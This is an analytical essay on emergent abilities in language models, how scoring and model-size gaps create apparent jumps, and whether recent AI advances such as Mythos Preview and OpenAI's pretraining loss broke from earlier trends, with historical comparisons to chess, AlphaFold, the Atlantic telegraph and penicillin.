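A broad index can rise smoothly even if some of the abilities behind it appear abruptly. AI researchers call this abrupt appearance *emergence*. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results. In a typical example, models over a wide range of sizes did no better than guessing, while still larger ones did much better.

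One example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 couldn't beat chance when given only one worked example. Its developers thought the model's design might be to blame and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times the training compute, so the design was not the obstacle. The scores of smaller models had given no sign of this improvement.

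### All-or-nothing scores

Some of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes on different steps are independent. If only a fully correct answer counts, the chance of success is

$$p^{50}$$

| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.001% |
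| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.97 | 1.5 | 21.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |

The number of wrong steps falls gradually, while the all-or-nothing score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

The same formula gives the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, which is ln 0.5 / ln *p*. That is about 7 steps when *p* is 0.9, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues from this that the length of task a model can finish may grow exponentially even as its gains in per-step accuracy shrink.

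Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported cases result from how answers are scored. They gave GPT-3 models addition and multiplication problems. When they counted only exact answers, the ability to produce four or five correct digits seemed to appear suddenly. Counting the wrong digits in the same answers instead showed smooth improvement with model size.

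They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks with 39 scoring methods. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that another researcher had identified there appeared under two of these methods. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. The second can produce a jump even without a chain of steps, because a small rise in the probability of the correct option can move it from second place to first.

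Small tests make abilities seem to appear more suddenly than they do. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, so it may look incapable. When Schaeffer and his co-authors generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's assumption of independent mistakes is false. A model that can't carry digits, for instance, will tend to get several digits of a sum wrong together. If mistakes cluster like this, a model with a 90% chance of getting each step right will finish more than 0.5% of 50-step tasks, and the curve will be less steep. They claim only that some reported cases of emergence are artefacts, not that real emergence is impossible.

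### Gaps between model sizes

A smooth trend can look like a sudden jump if researchers have tested only a few model sizes. Schaeffer and his colleagues had access to four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the second largest.

Suppose the odds of success on some task grow 30-fold with each tenfold increase in training compute. A model that starts at 3% will reach about 48% with ten times the compute and 97% with a hundred times. The ability will seem to appear suddenly to someone who tests only the first and last of these models. If they tested a new model at every doubling of compute, the success rate would rise by no more than about 25 percentage points from one model to the next.

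Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched the research on emergence for tasks where performance rose from chance to above 90% in one step of scaling. They found only a few, and describe two. GPT-3 made such a jump on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 did so on Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise given the odds at the time. Researchers had chosen Hindsight Neglect because larger models seemed to do worse on it.

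Both jumps came with a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training compute. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate by Sevilla and Roldán (2024) that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes around 20 months, and models released in between might well have shown partial success. On most other tasks with reported emergence, the jump was at most 50 percentage points.

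This is good evidence that models rarely go from incapable to reliable in a single step. It is less reassuring about abilities that are dangerous even when unreliable. An attacker whose AI system succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Shah and colleagues argue that the risks they worry about most depend on complex plans, which need reliable performance. That seems right for a plan that allows only one attempt, but less so for one that an attacker can easily repeat.

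### Why smoother scores don't settle the dispute

People often need the whole task done correctly. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Shah and colleagues accept this, even though smooth progress would support their plans. They also raise Yudkowsky's objection that people may find a metric that shows smooth progress only in hindsight.

Still, an all-or-nothing score can be predictable. A forecaster who knew that a task took 50 steps and had seen *p* rise from 0.80 to 0.90 could have expected the success rate to climb soon, even though nearly every attempt was still failing. But the forecaster would have had to know which steps mattered and measure them in advance.

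Smoother scores don't always remove the jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Size can be misleading, because a 13-billion-parameter model trained on more and better text had beaten the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and tested them throughout training on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

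On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, in English and Chinese. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then improved. The same threshold appeared on the two exams when the researchers used a continuous score, the probability a model gave to the correct option.

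They also checked the Brier score, which Schaeffer and his co-authors had used to show smooth progress on multiple-choice tasks. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but this doesn't show that the models had learned more, because a model can halve its score just by becoming less overconfident. On a question with four options, a model that is always certain and picks at random averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75.

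### Identical training with different results

Most studies of emergence train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines a model's random starting values and the order of its training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, one near zero and one much higher. The share of runs that succeeded mostly rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size.

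Zhao and colleagues then replaced the exact-match score with a continuous one, based on the model's loss on the worst digit in each answer, and the two groups remained. One wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, and an average over 40 digits could easily hide it, so it is reasonable to score only the worst digit even though this might seem to exaggerate failure.

The researchers couldn't afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took a trained model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and randomised part of its final layers in 80 different ways. They trained each version further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some versions ended near 0% on MMLU and others at 25% or above. Guessing gives 25%, so the first group had failed to answer in the right format. Much of what emerged was therefore the ability to use the multiple-choice format, not knowledge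 of the subjects. The versions still formed separate groups when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU questions, but the distribution of losses on the general training text had a single peak. All the versions of a model three times as large learned the format.

Luck can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of training runs learn a skill at four successive model sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size has about a 54% chance of seeing the skill appear at one size and stay. That size would look like a threshold, even though the share of runs that learn the skill rises by the same amount at each step.

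Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They used Pythia, a family of public models with copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but every model in the two largest sizes did. In the models that learned it, the probability assigned to the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies, at a point in training that varied from seed to seed.

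The jump came when the models learned which earlier words to attend to, which language models do with components called *attention heads*. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy just after the jump and inserted them into the copy just before it. This restored most of the missing performance, so the earlier copy already had most of what it needed. The number task required both a head that found the previous number and a head that copied the right one.

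These experiments show that small models can really acquire an ability abruptly. They don't show how much luck matters in the largest models, because nobody has trained hundreds of copies of such a model.

### Abilities and pretraining loss at OpenAI

In a recent account that covers the largest models, OpenAI lists what its models could do at different levels of pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity), measured on the company's own code.

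| Log-perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| about 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning in writing (GPT-4) |
| below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | A run of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| about 0.68–0.70 | Further major abilities, which OpenAI expects but can't identify |

These figures aren't comparable with the threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found, because the two were measured on different text. The differences among these figures look small. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose from about 37% at GPT-3.5's level to 47% at 0.76.

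OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began solving them one after another. The company says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. Its researchers could follow the loss closely and still be surprised by the abilities that appeared.

However, the list doesn't show that each ability has an exact threshold. OpenAI doesn't give the loss of the model it used just before the one at 0.76, so the gap between them could have been large. Solving an open problem is also almost entirely all-or-nothing, so a count of solved problems would have missed it if each earlier model was getting further through the proofs than the last. Other things besides loss also changed between models. As OpenAI points out, step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

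The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore hard to test. It predicts that something important will appear without specifying what, and a company looking for new abilities in a much better model will probably find some.

### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Researchers have had some success forecasting emergence in small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied *induction*, the ability to notice that B followed A earlier in a text and predict B when A appears again. To do this, a model first needs an attention head that looks at the previous word.

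Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed. They learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The previous-word head formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order in which it formed across models almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned induction. An alarm based on training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new models without changing it. All ten models with a larger design learned induction within the predicted 300-step window, as did nine of ten trained on a different artificial language.

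The rule can also give false alarms. Howe built a language in which looking at the previous word was useful for another reason, and trained ten models that could not learn induction from their data. The rule gave a false alarm for all ten, but not when it also required an early change in the model's behaviour. So a forecaster has to understand which internal parts an ability needs. Howe limits the result to small models and abilities whose mechanism is known, and nobody has a comparable account of how a model proves a theorem.

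*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction as a challenge for larger models and harder tasks. But some hard abilities develop over a long period. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter model on logical deduction problems. The model scored 0% up to training step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000, and 50% at the end of training, step 143,000. Someone who saw the score at step 50,000 would have had plenty of warning of the final one.

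### Sudden parts in a smooth average

Pretraining loss can fall smoothly even if every skill behind it arrives suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model learns separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most commonly useful ones first. If the *k*th most common skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, then after the model has learned *n* skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to

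$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a smooth curve with the same form as the ones researchers find when they plot loss against model size or data. With α = 0.4, the remaining loss falls by about 24% each time the number of skills doubles.

One test of the idea used an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. A small network learned each subtask abruptly, but at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. The hundredth most common subtask accounted for about one in 1,800 examples. When the network learned it, the average loss fell by roughly 0.05% of its starting value, too little to notice on a chart.

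The pattern is less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss of Pythia models on some individual words dropped sharply at one model size, but on most words it improved at several sizes, perhaps because several skills help to predict the same word. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) also found sudden improvements that the average had hidden. They split the loss into parts and grouped examples that improved at the same time, and some groups matched recognisable skills in arithmetic or English.

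If an ability needs several skills at once, it may appear only when the model learns the last of them. The loss curve can indicate roughly how much more a model has learned, but not whether it has learned that last skill. In the artificial problem, Michaud and colleagues knew how common every subtask was, so they could predict the rough order in which the network would learn them. But nobody knows which skills an ability like finding new proofs needs, or how often those skills occur in the training text.

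## Which AI advances have broken from their trend?

People often describe a new AI system as a leap, and older scores usually make it possible to check that claim. Doing so requires a trend in earlier results on the same metric, an estimate of how far ahead of that trend the new system was, and later results that show whether the lead lasted. It also requires some idea of whether inputs, such as spending or hardware, had risen too.

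AI metrics tend to improve quickly, so most of the advances below are months or a few years ahead of trend, well under the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial.

### Chess, photographs, Go and proteins

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs since 1984 by having them play one another. The top rating rose by about 55 Elo points a year until 2007, then by roughly 300 in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 took first place. That jump put the top rating about four years ahead of the trend, the largest lead in the series. Part of the gain came from hardware, because the association had tested the previous leaders on a 1.2 GHz processor and Deep Rybka 3 on a four-core 2.4 GHz one. The top rating then barely moved for about five years, and by then the old trend had caught up.

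The trend before AlexNet was much shorter. In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at the main object in a photograph, and the error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won with 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. AlexNet was 3.4 years ahead of a linear trend and about five years ahead of an exponential one, but a trend through two points can't show how much results normally vary.

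After AlexNet, the winning ImageNet error rate fell by around 38% a year, to about 3.6% by 2015. It had fallen by 9% in the year before AlexNet. AlexNet itself cut it by 41% in one year, which is close to the later rate, so the results would also fit a change in slope starting in 2011, with no separate jump. A large budget doesn't explain the improvement, since the team trained AlexNet in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

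DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion in October 2015. In DeepMind's own tournament, its strongest version rated 3,140 Elo, against 1,929 for Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs. DeepMind equated 230 points with about one amateur rank, so AlphaGo was about five ranks ahead. Go programs had been gaining very roughly one rank a year, so the jump was equivalent to about five years of progress. Hardware is the main complication in judging whether this broke from the trend.

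But that version ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo rated 2,181, or about one rank above Crazy Stone. Most of the lead over earlier programs therefore came from using far more hardware during play. The comparison leaves out the computing power DeepMind used for training, and it isn't exact, because Crazy Stone couldn't have made much use of graphics chips.

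Later versions improved even faster. AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 in October 2017, a gain of about 1,000 points a year. Some of that gain may be an artefact, since by then AlphaGo's main opponents were other versions of itself, but the rate of improvement had clearly changed.

AlphaFold is the best candidate for a large jump. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of a protein's building blocks that a team places close to the right position. On the hardest proteins, which have no known relative to copy from, the best team's median score was around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and a redesigned AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

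Scores rose so little in the decade before 2018 that a trend through the whole decade puts AlphaFold 2 decades ahead, but they had started to improve just before DeepMind entered the contest. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi judged that the first AlphaFold had brought about two contests' worth of progress in one, which would put it only one contest, or two years, ahead of the trend. If one contest's worth of progress was nine or ten points, the trend then implied a score of about 69 for 2020, and AlphaFold 2 was about four years further ahead.

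The gain lasted through the 2022 contest. DeepMind did not enter, but many of the leading teams built on AlphaFold 2. Effort had also jumped, because DeepMind, a well-funded company, had entered a field of mostly academic groups.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. The company claimed a leap in both finding software flaws and exploiting them, for example by working out an input that makes a flawed program run an attacker's code.

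Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks at the two skills separately. For exploits, the researchers combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index, similar to the general Epoch Capabilities Index. The best scores had followed a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

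Newer benchmarks clearly separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. One of them, ExploitGym, contains 898 real flaws in widely used software. Some people had concluded that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI explains that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that several of the first tests were nearly saturated.

The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The gains were clearest on simulated attacks with many stages.

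The evidence for a leap in finding software flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, records of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws, so spending on the search also rose sharply. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws in an equally well-funded search. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

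METR's time horizon measurements can't show how large the jump was. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with a wide margin of error. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours two months earlier, and the trend of doubling every 131 days predicted between 16 and 17 hours by April. A model seven months ahead of that trend would have had a horizon of about 50 hours, but METR's measurements are reliable only up to 16 hours.

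In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the alarm over this result. He pointed out that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that Mythos was not far off trend on the broader Epoch index. The first two points apply to every model on METR's chart, so they don't bear on whether Mythos was ahead of the others.

On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year. This put the model about five months ahead of the trend in general ability, a smaller lead than it had on exploits.

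Mythos's size might explain its lead. thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend given its size and the time that had passed, although being able to build larger models again was itself a break. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, it was the first of a group of models trained on a new generation of chips. Anthropic's next release after Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, fits this explanation. It was only about one point above the old trend line, which suggests that the gain came from something particular to Mythos and not from faster research across the company.

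Outsiders can't check how much computing power Mythos used. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has since said that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. These include some that were the most capable at the time, but Mythos could be an exception that took far more.

Another possibility is that Anthropic was only catching up, since its models had trailed OpenAI's on the general index. This could explain why Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's own trend. It explains the exploit results less well, because that trend included other companies' models, and catching up with the leaders wouldn't put Anthropic ahead of them.

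Chance may also have contributed. The interval for exploits excludes zero, but Epoch AI looked at security because Anthropic had already claimed a leap there, and anyone who compares a model with its predecessors in many fields will find one where it did unusually well. The AI Security Institute's results make pure chance unlikely, though the true lead could easily be closer to three months than seven.

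Later results give some support to a jump. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview, succeeding in 36.7% of runs on a test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for the preview and 16.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But GPT-5.5 was also above the old trend line, and two such models in quick succession may mean that the trend had become steeper.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

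The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss is larger when measured in years, but the trend before it is harder to define. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and then almost stopped falling. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for o3, a reasoning model from 2025. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, had much the same loss. The loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, and by autumn 2026 OpenAI had a model at about 0.76.

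Cotra and Denain measured the change by fitting two straight lines, which gave the sevenfold acceleration described earlier. That number depends on the fit, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI's newest internal model, which the fit leaves out, has a lower loss than any of the released ones, so the steep fall has continued.

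GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, interrupted the plateau with a loss of 0.876, but OpenAI then went back to models with a higher loss. A chart of every model therefore looks flatter in 2025 than a chart of record lows would. If the loss had fallen from GPT-4.5's level at the slow rate of 0.022 a year, OpenAI would have reached 0.76 in 2030, so the model that actually reached it was nearly four years early.

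But the slow line averages two very different periods. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at the slow line's rate. If we start from GPT-4 and include the plateau, the loss fell to 0.76 at about 0.04 a year, only twice the slow rate.

This fits the idea that OpenAI was making up for lost time. gw, who suggested that a backlog of research and computing power caused the break, adds that the dates are plausible. The model from around March 2026 and GPT-6.2 are five or six months apart, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. But OpenAI reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

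The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little test data.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, the chunks that a language model reads. Loss is an average per token, so if the new method split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as before would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change may have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the plateau look flatter than it was, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall two years later.

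Results from other companies also suggest that the break in OpenAI's trend is not purely an artefact. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data, using the same method of dividing text into tokens, and measured a loss of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This confirms that a loss much lower than GPT-4's is achievable, though a single model can't confirm the slope. Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. METR finds this break less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

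The break hasn't appeared in broader measures of ability. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index changed slope at the same time. Three METR researchers suggest this is because models also differ in how well they use long written answers. A company can improve that skill while the model's loss hardly changes, and both indices let models use it.

Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 support this explanation. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored only 137. OpenAI's recent break from trend may therefore be a real change in pretraining that partly replaced progress from reinforcement learning, without making overall progress much faster.

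### METR's assessment of Anthropic

At Anthropic, the clearer change is in capability scores. METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, and they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier rate.

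A year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate, the figure from Anthropic's benchmark index, puts a company 0.9 years, or about 11 months, ahead of its old trend. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives a lead of between six months and nearly two years.

Much of the evidence for a steeper slope comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models on METR's chart have the same dates as public models and score within two points of them, probably because they are versions of the same models. If so, the chart contains fewer independent results than it seems to.

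A later result supports the same conclusion as METR's estimate. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, describes an internal model from November that scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, and had a much lower pretraining loss.

METR attributed around 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but stressed how uncertain that share is. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these guesses very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and individual productivity is not the same as company-wide productivity. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

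In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on help from AI researchers. OpenAI's rate of progress on the public Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. If each company sped up only once, Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. Progress in the best models overall would then have sped up once, with a different company leading in each part of the period.

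This objection is serious, and it is consistent with METR's caveats. thezvi quotes METR as accepting that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The benchmark scores alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, and outsiders have little other evidence because of Anthropic's redactions.

The explanations predict different trends. If Anthropic switched late to reinforcement learning, its line should steepen once and then stay roughly straight. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the line should keep getting steeper. One year of scores is not enough to show which is happening.

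### Jumps, slopes and undecided cases

The table puts the cases side by side. "Lead" means the distance ahead of the earlier trend.

| Advance | Earlier trend | Lead | Later results | Inputs | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess ratings, 2008 | 24 years, steady | 4 years | Flat for about five years | Faster test computer | Temporary jump |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Two contests | 3–5 years | Fast progress continued | Cheap hardware | Jump or steeper slope |
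| AlphaGo, 2015 | Several years, rough | 5 years, or about 1 on a small machine | Much faster progress | Far more hardware | Jump and steeper slope |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Long but uneven | 4 years to decades | Rivals adopted it | Company entered an academic field | Jump |
| Mythos Preview, exploits, 2026 | About a year | 7 months (3–13) | Mythos 5 modestly better | Probably a larger model | Probable jump |
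| OpenAI's loss, 2026 | Over three years, uneven | Nearly 4 years | Newest model lower still | Backlog of research and compute | Steeper slope so far |
| Anthropic's index, 2025–2026 | About 19 months | 11 months (6–22) | November model higher | More AI labour | Steeper slope, perhaps with a jump |

The three recent cases could also turn out to be temporary, as the chess case did. In 2008, chess ratings were well above their trend, and someone might have expected faster progress from then on. The lead was not clearly temporary until results had been flat for five years.

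OpenAI's loss could turn out the same way. If a backlog caused the steep fall, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up, and the break will look like several years of delayed progress squeezed into one. If AI is now producing better training methods, loss should keep falling quickly without another unusual increase in computing power. OpenAI warns that progress on loss will eventually slow anyway, as models approach the limit of how well the text can be predicted, so a slowdown alone would not show that a backlog caused the break.

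## Can a metric move smoothly while useful output jumps?

OpenAI's pretraining loss broke from its trend in 2026, but broader measures of AI ability showed no matching break. Measured performance can also differ from what people get out of a technology, as it did with the first Atlantic telegraph cable and penicillin.

### The length of the message

The 1858 cable was faster than a ship only for messages of up to about 1,400 words. Figures from Grace imply that the cable carried roughly six words an hour and that a ship took about nine and a half days, however long the letter was. The 1866 cable carried eight words a minute, according to AVEVA's *Dot dot dash*. These speeds give the following times.

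| Message | Ship | 1858 cable | 1866 cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words (about 140 characters) | 9.5 days | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
| 1,400 words | 9.5 days | 9.5 days | 3 hours |
| 10,000 words | 9.5 days | 68 days | 21 hours |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a 140-character message, a length the researchers chose "somewhat arbitrarily". On that metric, the first cable, in 1858, produced a larger jump than the second, in 1866. For a 10,000-word report, the first cable brought no progress because it failed after six weeks, before it could have delivered the report, so the jump came in 1866.

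After the failure, people had to send messages by ship for another eight years. A plot of records doesn't show this, because a record never goes down.

The jump does not show up on a broader metric. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the information a line carries per second by the distance it covers, and finds no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts has since noticed errors in the page but doubts that they affect the conclusion. The metric gives no special weight to a line long enough to cross an ocean, so it can rise steadily while people on two continents suddenly become able to exchange news within hours.

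### Penicillin and syphilis

Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, pointed out that penicillin could have been a jump in effectiveness, cost or the number of people with the disease, among other measures. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) looked at these separately and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in US syphilis deaths or cases.

Syphilis deaths were already falling quickly by 1940. Their largest departure from trend, equal to five years of progress, came at about that time. Yet in June 1942 there was only enough American penicillin to treat ten people. A national campaign against syphilis had begun in 1938, which may explain some of the early fall. AI Impacts finds the timing strange and suspects it may have misunderstood something. The data on cases begin only in 1941, so they are a poor test of penicillin's effect.

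Penicillin doesn't seem to have been better than the older treatment, arsenic and bismuth, at curing patients who finished their treatment. The older treatment cured more than 90% of these patients, while penicillin's success rate was 85% early on and later fell to 60%. But the older treatment took about a year and had serious side effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients completed it. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could complete it.

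Multiplying the two rates gives a cure rate of about 0.25 × 0.90, or 23%, among patients who started the older treatment. If nearly everyone completed a course of penicillin, its cure rate was between 60% and 85%, roughly three to four times as high. The comparison is rough because the sources may define a cure differently.

Even so, AI Impacts doubts that penicillin was a large jump in the overall burden of treatment, because earlier progress had also been very fast. Salvarsan, an arsenic drug from 1910, had replaced mercury, which took years to administer and killed many patients. Deaths also fall slowly after a better drug appears, because factories have to make it, doctors have to adopt it, and syphilis can take decades to kill.

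### Software flaws

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined whether AI had sped up discovery. They used AI agents to collect and analyze public data on software flaws, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. They counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone had credited AI. They checked the agents' results but expect that some mistakes remain.

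Reports of software flaws rose the most. In this table, the yearly rate scales the 2026 count up to a full year.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, to date shown | Yearly rate, compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 18, perhaps 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
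| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

In most of the data that include severity, serious flaws rose less than minor ones. The exception is curl, where flaws above the lowest severity rose from 2 to 14. Only 3 of those 14 showed any sign of AI use, though people don't always disclose it.

The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose much less than the number reported. METR quotes VulnCheck, a security company, which counted 10% more of these exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while reported flaws of all kinds rose by 45%. Attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so delay may explain part of the gap. The gap may also mean that developers are fixing flaws once somebody reports them, in which case software could become safer even as the number of reported flaws rises sharply.

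### Mathematics since August

The evidence from mathematics was weaker. Submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is weak evidence of their value. So METR also looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians had compiled beforehand.

One list, by Ben Green, has about a hundred problems. Mathematicians solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. By mid-August 2026 they had solved two more and half of a third, with AI involved in two of the three. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, the chance of three or more in that period would be about 11%, so this alone is weak evidence that the rate has risen. AI also helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is on a list that Stephen Smale published in 1998. METR considered the seven Millennium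 Prize Problems too sparse to show a trend, because mathematicians had solved only one since 2000.

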